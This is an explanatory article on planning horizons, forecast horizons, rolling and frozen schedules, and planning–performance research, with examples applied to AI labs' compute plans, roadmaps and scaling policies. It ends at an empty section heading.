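# Planning horizons in organizations and in AI lab roadmaps

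## What a planning horizon is

A planning horizon is how far into the future a plan reaches. A shop that draws up next month's staff rota has a horizon of one month. A forestry agency may need a horizon of a century, because it plants trees that nobody will fell for decades. Companies commonly budget for one year and set strategy for about five. Researchers in management science, which applies mathematics and measurement to decisions in organizations, have spent decades studying how to choose a horizon. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice, and they order chips and buildings well before they know what the models that use them will be able to do.

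"Time horizon" has no standard definition, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Time Horizons and Technology Investments* (1992), an American study of whether companies invest with too short a view. The study's examples include the time a company needs to bring a new product to market, the time a competitor needs to copy it, and the time scale built into employees' pay and bonuses. The Academy concludes that every corporation has many horizons at once. A company can lengthen one without changing the others, so it helps to give them different names.

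### The time spans in a plan

Suppose an AI lab decides in January 2027 to build a data center to train and run its models. Its plan for the site covers five years. Construction takes two years, and the lab signs a ten-year contract for the land and electricity. Managers review the plan every quarter. These figures illustrate each term.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | How far into the future the plan reaches | Five years, to the end of 2031 |
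| Lead time | The time between deciding on something and having it in use | Two years, to January 2029 |
| Commitment period | The part of the plan that the lab cannot change, or only at a high cost | Ten years, to the end of 2036 |
| Review interval | The time between scheduled revisions of the plan | Three months |
| Trigger | An observed event or measurement that forces a revision before the scheduled date | The chip supplier announces a six-month delay |

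From 2032 to the end of 2036, the lab's contract will require it to pay for a site that its present plan does not cover. The planning horizon is how far ahead the managers have thought, and it is often shorter than the commitment period, which is how long they have bound themselves.

The other figures can also change independently. The managers could meet monthly and still have a five-year plan and a ten-year contract. They could extend the plan to 2036 without signing anything. They could also negotiate a clause that lets them leave after year four, which would shorten the commitment without changing the horizon. Lead time is less flexible because the lab only partly controls it. More money may speed up construction, but the lab has to wait until the grid operator can provide the power connection.

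The spans are separate, but they constrain one another, so some combinations won't work. Factory planners have written down these constraints. *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling* (Lin, Krajewski and colleagues, 1994) covers a factory's timetable of which finished goods it will make and when. The factory replans every R weeks (its review interval) and freezes the next F weeks of the timetable (its commitment period). The cumulative lead time, CLT, is the time taken by the longest chain of buying and making that leads to the finished product.

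Take a factory that freezes six weeks and replans every two. When the planners sit down again, four weeks of the old timetable are still frozen. Lin and colleagues label this overlap L, so that L = F − R. Only after those four weeks can the planners use their new forecasts, over a stretch of T further weeks. Their full view ahead is therefore T + L, and if they want to avoid rushing orders through in every cycle, they need

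T + L ≥ R + max(F, CLT).

The planning horizon must be at least the review interval plus the longer of the commitment period and the lead time. For example, if planners review the plan every two weeks and the lead time is nine weeks, which is longer than the commitment period, they must plan at least eleven weeks ahead so that nine weeks remain at the next review.

For the data center, the same sum depends on which commitment is counted. The two-year build requires a horizon of two and a quarter years, which the lab's five-year plan easily covers. If the ten-year electricity contract is counted instead, the lab needs ten and a quarter years, far more than the plan provides. A factory cannot freeze output it has not yet scheduled, but a lab can sign for electricity it has no plan to use. A lab can therefore violate the inequality when it signs a contract, though the violation is still a warning.

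People inside one organization will also want different settings. Lin and colleagues describe how a marketing department might prefer short freezes and frequent reviews so that it can accept late changes to orders, while manufacturing might prefer long freezes and fewer reviews so that it can work without interruption. An AI lab could have the same disagreement between researchers who have just found a better way to train a model and the people building facilities for the old one.

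An organization can revise its plans when certain events, called triggers, occur, instead of at scheduled reviews. The Global Treasurer's *Ambition to Action* (2014) describes how, from 2011, units of Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, could change their own targets and forecasts whenever an event called for it. An event meant "whatever is important for your unit", which leaves nearly everything to judgment. With a stricter trigger, the organization sets the measurement and threshold beforehand. For example, a lab could decide to reopen its plan if the cost of training a given model falls by half. An organization can also combine scheduled reviews with triggers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, publishes periodic reports on the overall risk from its models. It also promises a separate analysis whenever it publicly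 deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public.

### Fixed and rolling plans

A fixed plan keeps the same end date however often managers review it, so its horizon gets shorter every quarter. If the data center plan is fixed, it ends in December 2031, and by January 2030 it covers only the next two years. A second data center approved that month would open just after the plan ends.

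A rolling plan moves its end date forward at each revision. In April 2027 the managers drop the quarter that has passed and add the first quarter of 2032, so the plan again covers five years. Sethi and Sorger, in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*, describe the procedure as a loop. A manager forecasts some number of periods, makes only the decisions that cannot wait, and lets the period pass. Then the manager forecasts further periods, perhaps corrects the old forecasts, and makes the decisions that have become urgent. Most of a rolling plan is therefore provisional. The lab uses its figures for 2031 to help it decide what to sign in 2027, and it may rewrite them many times before 2031.

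Fixed and rolling schedules deal with forecast errors differently. With a fixed production schedule, according to Lin and colleagues, a factory holds enough spare stock to cover the errors. A lab's equivalent would be spare computing capacity, which is expensive. With a rolling schedule, the factory revises the plan itself, and each revision can disrupt orders for parts and materials further down the chain, a problem production planners call "nervousness". Many firms combine the two approaches by freezing the near part of the schedule and rolling the rest. The data center example also combines them, with a frozen contract inside a rolling plan.

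In planning theory, the forecast horizon of a rolling plan is the number of periods that managers must forecast to get today's decision right. Information about later periods cannot change that decision. If nothing that could happen after 2030 would alter a lab's choice in January 2027, for example, its forecast horizon is four years. Managers choose their planning horizon, but they have to find the forecast horizon, which depends on the problem and may not exist.

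### Forecasts, targets and commitments

A date in a plan can be a prediction, a goal or a promise. For example, a lab's engineers may predict that a new building will take between 22 and 28 months to construct, most likely 24. The chief executive wants it open in 20 months, and the sales department has promised a customer computing capacity after 30 months. The same plan can list all of these numbers under the heading "opening date".

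A forecast is what people expect to happen, a target is what they want to happen, and a commitment is what they have promised. The OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* distinguishes forecasts from goals and describes planning as finding actions that would make the forecast match the goal. If engineers expect a project to take 24 months and the chief executive wants it done in 20, the plan is the set of actions meant to save those four months.

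A commitment also differs from a forecast in form. *Estimation Is Not Evil*, an opinion column about software projects in Communications of the ACM, notes that an estimate is a range, while a customer needs a single date. It recommends setting that date by adding a calculated reserve for risks to the estimate. On that reading, the 30 months promised to the customer include a reserve, and a manager who orders the team to "take out the fat" is removing the resources set aside for problems. The commitment period is how long the promise remains hard to break.

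Organizations confuse targets, forecasts and the allocation of money partly because a single budget figure has to serve for all three. Statoil's budget used to do all of them in one process. Slides from the Agile Alliance (2016) show how the company separated them, defining the target as "what we want to happen" and the forecast as "what we think will happen". Combining them gives people an incentive to bias their forecasts. An ambitious sales target cannot also be an unbiased sales forecast, as The Global Treasurer puts it, and staff who believe they have one chance a year to get money will seldom forecast their costs honestly.

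AI labs publish forecasts, targets and commitments, sometimes on one page. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood on October 19, 2026, contains all three. In the forecast, Anthropic calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy or AI itself. The target is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. The commitment is to keep protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons at least as rigorous as they are now, though Anthropic declines to assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

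### Four kinds of AI document

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer normally writes it, and the developer's managers, a regulator or an outside reviewer decide whether to allow that use. The developer can withdraw the argument at any time, even when it can no longer withdraw the system. For example, after it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

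A **scaling policy** is a lab's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards it needs as its models grow more capable. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic can revise its policy fairly easily, since the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes and the board approves them. It is harder to undo other people's reliance on the policy, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such policies for their own rules.

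A **roadmap** lists what an organization means to achieve and by when, which helps decide which projects get staff and money. The organization's leaders and teams write it. Anthropic shows the full version of its roadmap to all full-time employees and publishes a redacted one. Very little in a roadmap is binding. Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments", but it has committed to grading its progress publicly, which discourages it from quietly dropping a goal.

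A **compute plan** sets out how a lab will obtain chips, data centers and power, and includes the contracts for them. Executives and finance staff draw it up with suppliers. It determines how much computing the lab will have some years later to train and run models. It is the hardest of these documents to reverse, because the lab may have to keep paying for a half-finished building or an unused power supply.

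### METR's "time horizon" is something else

In writing about AI progress, "time horizon" often refers to a measure of what AI models can do, not to planning. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current measurements, defines a model's time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

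A model with a "time horizon" of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours. The figure does not measure how long the model itself works, how far ahead it plans, or how far ahead its makers should plan, so "task-length measure" is a less misleading name. It matters to planners as one of the things they try to forecast, and they often express its growth as a doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large.

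### What to change when the future is hard to predict

If the lab with the data center comes to doubt its forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2030, it can shorten its plan to two or three years and stop writing down numbers nobody believes. But the building will still take two years and the contract will still run for ten, so the lab's commitments would extend beyond its plan.

A lab can keep its five-year plan and review it every month. Managers would then learn of changes sooner, but that helps only if part of the plan can still be revised. They could also add triggers, but would have to decide in advance which events deserve one. Alternatively, the lab can commit to less by signing a shorter contract with an option to renew, or by building half the site now and half later. Suppliers may well charge more for such terms, and the lab could run short of computing power if its models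 improve faster than expected.

When AI capabilities are hard to predict, planners could look less far ahead, review their plans more often, commit to less, or combine these approaches. The best choice may differ between a safety case, which a developer can rewrite in weeks, and a power contract that runs until 2036.

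## Models and simulations of how far ahead to plan

Management scientists first studied how far ahead to plan by asking how much of a product a company should make or order now if demand will vary from month to month. Sometimes the answer depends on only the next few months, and the theory of forecast horizons describes when this is the case.

Modigliani and Hohn (1955), in *Production Planning Over Time and the Nature of the Expectation and Planning Horizon*, considered a company that knows how much it must deliver in each future period and wants to minimize its costs. It can produce early and pay for storage, or produce later, perhaps at a more expensive pace. They showed that under certain conditions, especially when storage is expensive compared with production, the cheapest schedule divides into stretches of time that the company can plan independently. Next year's demand may therefore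 not affect how much the company should produce this month.

*Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem* states that a bottleneck marks the end of a stretch. In Modigliani and Hohn's model, the bottleneck is that stock cannot fall below zero. If the cheapest schedule empties the warehouse at the end of June, everything the company makes up to that point goes to customers by then. A full warehouse can have a similar effect, because the company has no room to store more for July, however much it expects to sell.

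### The Wagner-Whitin ordering problem

In *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*, Wagner and Whitin (1958) found similar breaks in a problem small enough to solve by hand. A shop pays a fixed cost for each order and also pays to store unsold stock. Larger orders reduce its ordering costs but increase its storage costs.

Suppose a shop pays 100 per order and 1 to store a unit for one period. Customers want 60 units in period 1, 60 in period 2 and 110 in period 3. The shop starts with no stock and must meet all demand on time, which leaves it four sensible plans.

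| Periods with an order | Units ordered | Ordering cost | Storage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 100 | 280 | 380 |
| 1 and 2 | 60, then 170 | 200 | 110 | 310 |
| 1 and 3 | 120, then 110 | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 60, 60, then 110 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The cheapest plan is to order 120 units now and 110 in period 3. The forecast horizon is three periods, because news about period 4 or later cannot change the first order. Storing the 110 units for period 3 from period 2 or earlier would cost at least 110, while a new order costs only 100. The shop will therefore always order in period 3, whatever happens later, and has no reason to carry stock into that period. This means periods 1 and 2 can be planned separately, and for them one order of 120 costs 160 in total, while two orders of 60 cost 200.

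Wagner (2004) explains the general shortcut in *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"*. The planner solves the problem for one period, then two, then three, and stops when the best plan includes an order in the latest period. The decisions for all earlier periods are then final. In a 50-period problem, if the best plan for the first five periods has an order in period 5, the planner can settle periods 1 to 4 without knowing the demand in periods 6 to 50.

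The shortcut sometimes needs more than three periods of forecasts. Suppose customers want only 50 units in period 3. The best plan for three periods now starts with an order of 60. If the shop then learns that it will need 30 units in period 4, the best first order becomes 120, but if it will need 100, the best first order stays at 60.

A wrong guess adds fairly little to the cost here, though. A shop that orders 60 when it should have ordered 120 pays 310 over the four periods instead of 290, or 7 percent more. If it orders 120 when it should have ordered 60, it pays 360 instead of 350. A planner who cannot find a forecast horizon can still calculate how much the missing information might cost.

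### How long forecast horizons turn out to be

*Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* (Federgruen and Tzur, 1994) presents a quick way to find the shortest forecast horizon, even when prices and order costs change over time. For a given period, the procedure lists all the dates on which the latest order could fall under some possible future demand. It then traces each possibility back to the start. If they all begin with the same first order, the planner can stop forecasting.

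They tried the procedure on 435 invented problems in which demand, order costs, unit prices and storage costs all varied from period to period. In 20 of the 25 main groups of problems, the median forecast horizon contained only two orders, counting the one the company was about to place. In the other five, it contained three. With these forecasts, the company could typically settle its decisions for a period about half as long as the forecast horizon. A company that wants to settle the next three months might therefore need forecasts for about six.

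The horizons varied much more when measured in periods, because it makes sense to order less often when each order costs more. In one set of problems, the median forecast horizon was 6 periods when an order cost at most 50, and 19 when it could cost up to 1,000. By the same logic, an AI lab would have to look further ahead when it builds data centers, which have large fixed costs, than when it rents computing power by the month.

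More variation shortened the forecast horizon. Federgruen and Tzur kept the average order cost at about 500 and changed only its spread. The median horizon was 34 periods when costs stayed between 475 and 525, and 19 when they ranged from 1 to 1,000. A period with unusually cheap orders or unusually high demand is a clear time to order again, whatever comes later. If the periods are much alike, many plans cost nearly the same, and a small change far in the future can alter which one is cheapest.

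### When demand is uncertain

Demand in Federgruen and Tzur's problems fluctuates but is not uncertain, because the planner knows every figure up to the forecast horizon. Real planners face a range of possible demand for next month and a wider range for next year.

Uncertain demand lengthens the forecast horizon, according to *Infinite Horizon Production Scheduling in Time-Varying Systems Under Stochastic Demand*. The paper proves that a forecast horizon exists if costs and revenues rise in proportion to quantity and demand never stops permanently. It also gives a formula for calculating one before forecasting demand. The formula uses only the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later costs, and upper and lower limits on demand and on production and storage costs.

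Kleindorfer and Kunreuther (1978), in *Stochastic Horizons for the Aggregate Planning Problem*, model a company that meets changing demand with overtime and stored goods. Higher expected demand never reduces what the company makes today, so the planner can find upper and lower limits for today's output. The planner then weighs those limits against the cost of gathering and processing more information. In the paper's example the resulting horizon is short, and Kleindorfer and Kunreuther expect the same in many realistic cases.

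The two results are compatible because they use different tests. A strict forecast horizon requires that no later information could change today's decision. Kleindorfer and Kunreuther allow the planner to stop when further forecasting would cost more than it is worth. The looser test is more useful to a manager, but only if the manager can put a limit on the loss from being wrong.

When no forecast is available beyond some date, Sethi and Sorger treat it as infinitely expensive, or treat the later period as completely uncertain, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to what will happen. A planner can still check whether anything after that date matters to today's decision.

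### Rolling plans in simulations

The theorems concern a single decision, but most companies use rolling plans. When a company plans repeatedly, a method that finds the best plan for the next ten periods may do worse than a cruder one. Researchers have tested this by simulating companies over long stretches of time.

K. R. Baker published an early study of this kind in 1977. According to *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules* (Kazan, Nagi and Rump, 2000), Baker showed that applying the Wagner-Whitin method on a rolling basis costs very little more than the best possible plan if demand is certain and changing the plan is free. Lin and colleagues add that Baker's study and later ones found no single best horizon, since the best length depends on the product's costs. One of those studies, by Carlson, Beckmann and Kropp in 1982, tested the effect of extending the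 horizon past the last reliable forecast. *Demand forecast accuracy and performance of inventory policies* (Dellaert and Jeunet, 2003) summarizes its finding that, in some situations, more information was always better.

In their own simulation, Kazan and colleagues tested how planning further ahead affects a factory's costs. The factory plans between 4 and 16 periods ahead, carries out one period and plans again, for 1,040 periods. Storing a unit for one period costs 1, and setting up a production run costs 20, 40, 60 or 80. The factory also pays for changing its plans. If a setup costs 40, adding an unplanned run in the coming period costs an extra 20 and canceling a planned one costs 10. These charges are lower for more distant periods and disappear after the tenth. The researchers compared the factory's total cost with that of a planner who knew all future demand.

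In one set of experiments, the factory never revised its forecasts, so the only new information in each round was the demand for one more period at the end of the plan. Costs approached the perfect-foresight figure as the horizon grew. Set-up and storage costs were already close to that figure with a horizon of six periods, so planning further ahead helped mostly by reducing changes to the plan.

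In another set, the factory revised all its forecasts in every round. Costs still leveled off as the horizon grew, but at a much higher level, so looking further ahead did not make up for the changing forecasts. With a set-up cost of 40, every planning method cost over 70 percent more than planning with perfect foresight. Kazan and colleagues designed the experiment to compare planning methods, and they warn against using their figures to choose a horizon, because a longer plan also contains more entries that can change.

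Clark (2005), in *Rolling horizon heuristics for production planning and set-up scheduling with backlogs*, tested horizon length more directly by simulating a production line that loses time whenever it switches products. Clark varied forecast accuracy, spare capacity and the length of the plan. Planning past the next update was better even when forecasts were very uncertain, and the size of the forecast errors had little effect on which horizon to use. Urban and Russell (1993), in *Horizon Extensions for Rolling Production Schedules*, also found that planning beyond the frozen part of a schedule is worthwhile when forecast errors are relatively large.

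These results are evidence against shortening a company's planning horizon because its forecasts are poor. The distant part of a rolling plan can be wrong and still improve the next decision, because it stops the planner from acting as if the business were about to close. But Clark's result gives only a minimum. A company that reviews its plan every quarter should look more than a quarter ahead, but the result doesn't determine whether it should look one year ahead or five.

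In at least one model, every extension of the planning horizon improves a company's results. Baker and Peterson (1979), in *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules*, studied a company with quadratic costs, which make large deviations disproportionately expensive. The company could also improve its results greatly by specifying the position in which each plan must end. Without an end condition, a plan will usually run stock down to nothing in its last period, because it ignores what happens afterward. McClain and Thomas (1977), in *Horizon Effects in Aggregate Production Planning with Seasonal Demand*, took their end conditions from the pattern a company would settle into if the same seasons repeated forever.

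End conditions matter for AI labs as well. A five-year compute plan that assigns no value to chips and buildings at its end will make purchases in year four look wasteful. The lab can extend the plan or estimate what these assets will be worth when it ends. The estimate takes less work, but it depends on a forecast of the years after the plan.

Simple rules often do well when the horizon is short. The Silver-Meal rule extends an order to cover another period as long as doing so lowers the average cost per period. Dellaert and Jeunet's literature review finds that this rule often beats the Wagner-Whitin method over short horizons, while Wagner-Whitin tends to do better over long ones. An exact method like Wagner-Whitin fits its orders to the end of the plan, which is a mistake when the end is only an arbitrary cutoff.

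Lead times can make a short horizon unworkable even if every forecast is right. In an example by Dellaert and Jeunet, a factory makes a product from four components and knows demand exactly for the next four periods. In the third round of planning, it learns the demand for period 6, and its best new plan requires 249 units of one component in period 2. Period 2 is already over, and the factory had only 221 units. To have the other 28, it would have had to plan for them one round earlier.

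Better forecasts would help too. Dellaert and Jeunet put typical forecast errors at 30 to 70 percent and think determined companies could cut them to between 10 and 20 percent. In their simulations, reducing the errors was always worthwhile, although whether there was any error mattered more than how large it was.

### The cost of changing the plan

Federgruen and Tzur distinguish two causes of nervousness, the disruption that spreads when a factory keeps revising its schedule. One is better data about periods already in the plan. The other is extending the plan by one period, which can change earlier decisions even when the data stay the same. Planning as far as the forecast horizon solves only the second problem, because a company's forecasts will keep changing however far ahead it looks.

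Planners usually deal with changing forecasts by freezing the near part of the plan, which may add little to costs. Sridharan and colleagues (1987), in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, ran simulations in which they varied the length of the plan and of its frozen part. Freezing up to half of the plan had little effect on production and storage costs under a wide range of conditions. Freezing a set number of orders worked better than freezing a set number of weeks.

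Lin and colleagues studied how long to freeze a schedule and how often to review it in eight settings. They varied the complexity of the product, the growth of forecast errors over time and the cost of changing the schedule, which was ten times higher in some settings than in others. The length of the frozen part always affected total costs, while the effect of the review interval depended on the setting. Lead times and the cost of changes mattered more to both choices than forecast errors, which played a fairly small role.

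Lin and colleagues found that when changes are expensive, it can be cheaper to freeze more of the plan and review the rest more often, even though managers might be expected to review plans less often in that case. The frozen part protects suppliers from disruption while the company updates the later part. An AI lab could do the same by freezing chip orders due within six months and reviewing everything after that each month.

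Other evidence favors replanning less often. In a 1993 simulation by Zhao and Lee, which Lin and colleagues describe, less frequent replanning improved the system's performance. *Impact of forecast horizon on replanning frequencies* modeled a paint company with a three-month forecast and known demand. In its preliminary results, replanning every two months cost less than the other intervals tested. The studies' results differ partly because they include different costs, and a company that pays little for changes has less reason to limit its replanning. Companies that use rolling budgets must also choose how often to revise them.

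### The value of waiting

Freezing a plan makes sense when the decision is routine and another order will follow soon. Before a large decision that a company cannot undo, waiting to learn more may be more valuable. Most planning models do not account for the value of waiting. Forel (2021) points out in *Rolling-horizon production planning for seasonal and uncertain demand* that standard models treat forecasts as correct and adjust only after the forecasts change. Models that allow for later adjustments lead to less conservative first decisions and lower overall costs, because the company does not have to prepare for everything at once.

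Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal odds. If the company starts now, it gains 60 or loses 40, for an average gain of 10. If it waits until it knows the project's value, it goes ahead only if that value is 160, so it gains 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 30. Waiting is better if the delay costs less than 20.

That figure of 20 is the chance of the bad outcome (one half) multiplied by the loss the company avoids (40), so it does not depend on how good the good outcome is. If the project could be worth 260 instead of 160, starting now would be worth 60 on average and waiting would be worth 80, still a difference of 20. A bigger payoff may well increase the cost of delay, though, since the company goes without it for longer.

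The company may also be able to pay to delay the decision. Suppose it can pay 10 now to reserve the site and keep the original opening date. It pays the other 90 only if the news is good, and loses the 10 if the news is bad.

| Decision | Result if the project is worth 160 | Result if it is worth 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | +60 | −40 | 10 |
| Reserve the site for 10 | +60 | −10 | 25 |
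| Wait, before any cost of delay | +60 | 0 | 30 |

Reserving the site is always better than starting now, and it is better than waiting if the delay would cost more than 5. For an AI lab, the reservation might be an option on land or a place in the queue for a power connection. Deciding how much capacity to order is a separate problem.

The example assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the news is right only three times in four, waiting is worth 17.5 on average, and it is a mistake if the delay costs more than 7.5. If the news is right less than 60 percent of the time, waiting adds nothing, because the project would still look profitable after a bad report and the company would build it either way. As with a forecast horizon, information that cannot change a decision has no value for that decision.

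An organization that wants to wait should therefore know what information it is waiting for. A lab might postpone a data center until it has tested a cheaper training method, which could change the size of the site. If no test result would change the size, the lab only loses time by waiting. An organization will underestimate the value of waiting if others would bear part of the loss and it counts only its own. If a lab publishes a model's weights, for example, most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

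### Which assumptions fail for AI

*Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems*, a bibliography of more than 200 papers, shows that this theory comes mostly from work on inventory, production, expanding capacity, replacing machines and warehousing. In these problems, it can be reasonable to assume that the planner knows the costs, that the business will work the same way next year and that nobody reacts to the plan. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for an AI lab.

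The assumption of a stable structure matters most for the finding that forecast errors have little influence on the best plan. In Lin and colleagues' model, average demand never changes and the forecasts are unbiased, so errors in one direction tend to cancel errors in the other. AI labs are forecasting a trend, so if a lab misjudges the pace of progress, its forecasts for every later year will be wrong in the same direction and by a growing amount. Clark's advice to plan beyond the next update probably still holds, because a lab has to order things before it needs them, but there is less reason to believe that the size of the error hardly matters.

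Unknown costs can also invalidate a forecast horizon. The shop in the first example could ignore period 4 because it knew an order in period 3 would cost 100. If that order cost 160, the best three-period plan would start with 60 units instead of 120. A lab does not know what it will cost to train a particular model in three years, or how much computing power a particular ability will require. It can test its decision against a range of costs, and if the decision stays the same throughout, it can ignore the uncertainty.

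A rival can reduce the value of waiting. Suppose two labs each face the project described above, and starting now is worth 10 to each whatever the other does. If both wait, each can expect 30. But if one starts and takes customers from the other, the one that waited loses 25 and is left with 5. A lab that expects its rival to start will therefore start too, and both will end up with 10. Both would be better off if they agreed to wait, but neither lab would learn this from its own planning model, because the model treats the loss from delay as fixed.

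The simulations also measure a plan by its average cost over hundreds or thousands of periods. This works for a factory, which can order less in April after ordering too much in March, but a lab builds only a few large data centers, and one mistake could ruin it. Averages are even less suitable for safety decisions, where a single failure may do harm that later successes cannot make up for. For those decisions, the planner also needs to know how bad the worst plausible outcome is.

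These objections weaken the forecast-horizon test less than they weaken the numbers. The test requires a point after which events no longer affect the present decision, such as the moment when the shop runs out of stock. Chip replacement may provide such a point. Wagner notes that the ordering problem has the same mathematical form as deciding when to replace equipment, with different costs. If a lab will replace its chips in 2030 whatever happens, what it expects to run in 2032 need not affect which chips it buys now. The building and the power contract will outlast those chips and have no such break in 2030. The lab might be able to choose its chips with a three-year forecast but need a much longer one before it signs the power contract.

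## Surveys of planning, horizon length and company performance

Researchers have mostly studied company planning by sending questionnaires to managers and comparing the answers with the companies' results. They have asked whether companies that plan formally perform better, whether companies that look further ahead perform better, and whether companies shorten their horizons when the future gets harder to predict. The answers to these questions are easy to confuse. Evidence for formal planning, for example, is not evidence for long plans, because a company can plan the next twelve months in great detail or sketch the next twenty years on a single page.

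### Formal planning and performance

Most of the research is about formal planning, in which a company analyzes its strengths and surroundings, sets goals, and draws up plans for reaching them. The results conflicted for decades, so several researchers have used meta-analyses to combine the results of many studies into one estimate.

*Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (Boyd, 1991) combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. Boyd suspected that poor measurement had hidden part of the effect. *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance* (Miller and Cardinal, 1994) used 26 studies and concluded that planning improves performance. Miller and Cardinal attributed most of the conflict between earlier results to differences in research methods, and found that the companies' circumstances, which other researchers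 had often considered important, made little difference.

George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, collected 87 correlations between planning and performance from 31 studies. The average was about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.26 when they counted each study only once. With a correlation of 0.23, about 57 percent of the companies that plan more than the typical company would also perform better than it, compared with 50 percent if planning and performance were unrelated.

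Estimates vary widely around the average. For private American companies, the estimate was 0.42 when researchers looked at formal planning, measured performance by whether the company achieved its goals, and took both measures from the same source. It fell almost to zero when they measured efficiency instead. Planning may help an organization achieve its goals without making it more efficient. The results did not differ significantly between public and private organizations, or between the United States and other countries.

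In 24 of the 31 articles, the same source supplied the data on both planning and performance, and a manager who is proud of the company's planning may also overrate its results. When researchers used more than one source, the estimate was 0.16 lower, which would reduce the 0.42 to about 0.25. One of two statistical tests also showed signs that journals had published favorable results more readily than unfavorable ones. The true average may well be below 0.23, but these problems probably don't account for the whole link between planning and performance.

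Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, used a much larger collection of 183 samples. They found stronger effects in manufacturing, in larger companies and in organizations with high environmental uncertainty, whose markets or other surroundings are hard to predict. The strength of these effects depended partly on how researchers measured planning and performance. Even so, the finding is evidence against giving up formal planning when the future is unclear. An AI lab could apply it with either a one-year or a five-year plan.

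### The dispute between Ansoff and Mintzberg

Two management scholars, Igor Ansoff and Henry Mintzberg, argued bitterly over whether planning still helps in uncertain times. Ansoff held that formal planning benefits companies in both stable and unstable surroundings. Especially in unstable surroundings, Mintzberg favored "logical incrementalism", in which a company moves in small steps and lets its strategy emerge from what it learns. He also argued that planning is different from strategic thinking and doesn't necessarily contribute to it.

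Managers who follow Ansoff and those who follow Mintzberg disagree about how much a company can learn by analysis before it acts. If a retailer wants to sell abroad, Ansoff's followers would study the foreign markets, choose three countries and schedule shop openings. Mintzberg's might open one shop and see who comes in before deciding what to do next.

Brews and Hunt (1999) tested Ansoff's and Mintzberg's positions by analyzing the planning practices of 656 firms. They found that good planning includes both formal plans and small steps, particularly in unstable environments. Firms in those environments were much better at planning and more willing to change their formal plans. Instability did not remove the need for formal planning or reverse its relation to performance. The findings support Ansoff's view that firms should write formal plans and Mintzberg's view that they should be willing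 to change them.

Brews and Hunt found that formal planning was linked to company performance only after at least four years. Companies may need that long to learn to plan well, or those that gain nothing from planning may give it up sooner, leaving the ones it suits. A survey that compares this year's planning with this year's profits cannot tell these explanations apart, and it could miss a benefit that takes years to appear.

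George and colleagues go further than Brews and Hunt and conclude that the critics' case lacks empirical support. Their correlations cannot establish this, because a company that is already doing well can more easily afford a planning department.

### Companies that disappear

Surveys also tend to miss companies that have failed or been taken over. Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994), in an article also called *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, followed 113 large American manufacturers for over a decade. In interviews, 70 companies said they regularly developed a formal corporate plan and 43 said they did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in return on capital.

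Raters then classified the companies using more than 500 items of information about how they planned. Several companies that had answered yes turned out not to have a real corporate plan. The raters called planning "strategic" if it dealt with how to allocate resources over the long run, and "financial" if it consisted mainly of budgets and projected trends.

| Type of planning | Companies | Average return on capital, 1977–81 | Still independent in 1991 |
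|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, for the whole corporation | 24 | 12.0% | 67% |
| Strategic, within divisions only | 37 | 11.2% | 70% |
| Financial, for the whole corporation | 34 | 10.5% | 39% |
| Financial, within divisions only | 11 | 9.2% | 55% |
| No longer-term plans | 7 | 13.2% | 29% |

The seven companies without longer-term plans had the highest average return at first, though excluding one very profitable company lowers it to 10.4 percent. By 1991, only two of the seven were still independent. A researcher who began the study that year would have found only those two and could have concluded that companies do well without planning.

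Seven companies are too few to prove much, and losing independence is not always a failure, since a buyer may pay shareholders a good price. The difference between strategic and financial planners was measured in larger groups, and it remained when Capon and colleagues controlled for company size, industry, diversification and the age of product lines. But better managers may produce both better plans and sounder companies, and controlling for these factors would not rule that out.

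Studying only successful companies can also make planning look harmful. *An Investigation of the Planning-Performance Conundrum in a Dynamic Macroentrepreneurial Environment* (Ensley, Carland and Carland, 2003) examines entrepreneurs who had created new products, markets or industries and who planned systematically. All of their firms were highly successful, but those that planned more intensively performed worse. Ensley and colleagues suggest that such entrepreneurs may follow a rapidly changing vision instead of a strategic plan.

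Surveying only firms that succeeded could produce the same pattern. If a start-up can succeed through either a brilliant product or careful planning, the careful planners among the successful start-ups will tend to have weaker products. They may earn less than the others even though planning kept them in business. A comparison of today's leading AI labs would have the same problem, because it would leave out the labs that failed.

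### Longer horizons and performance

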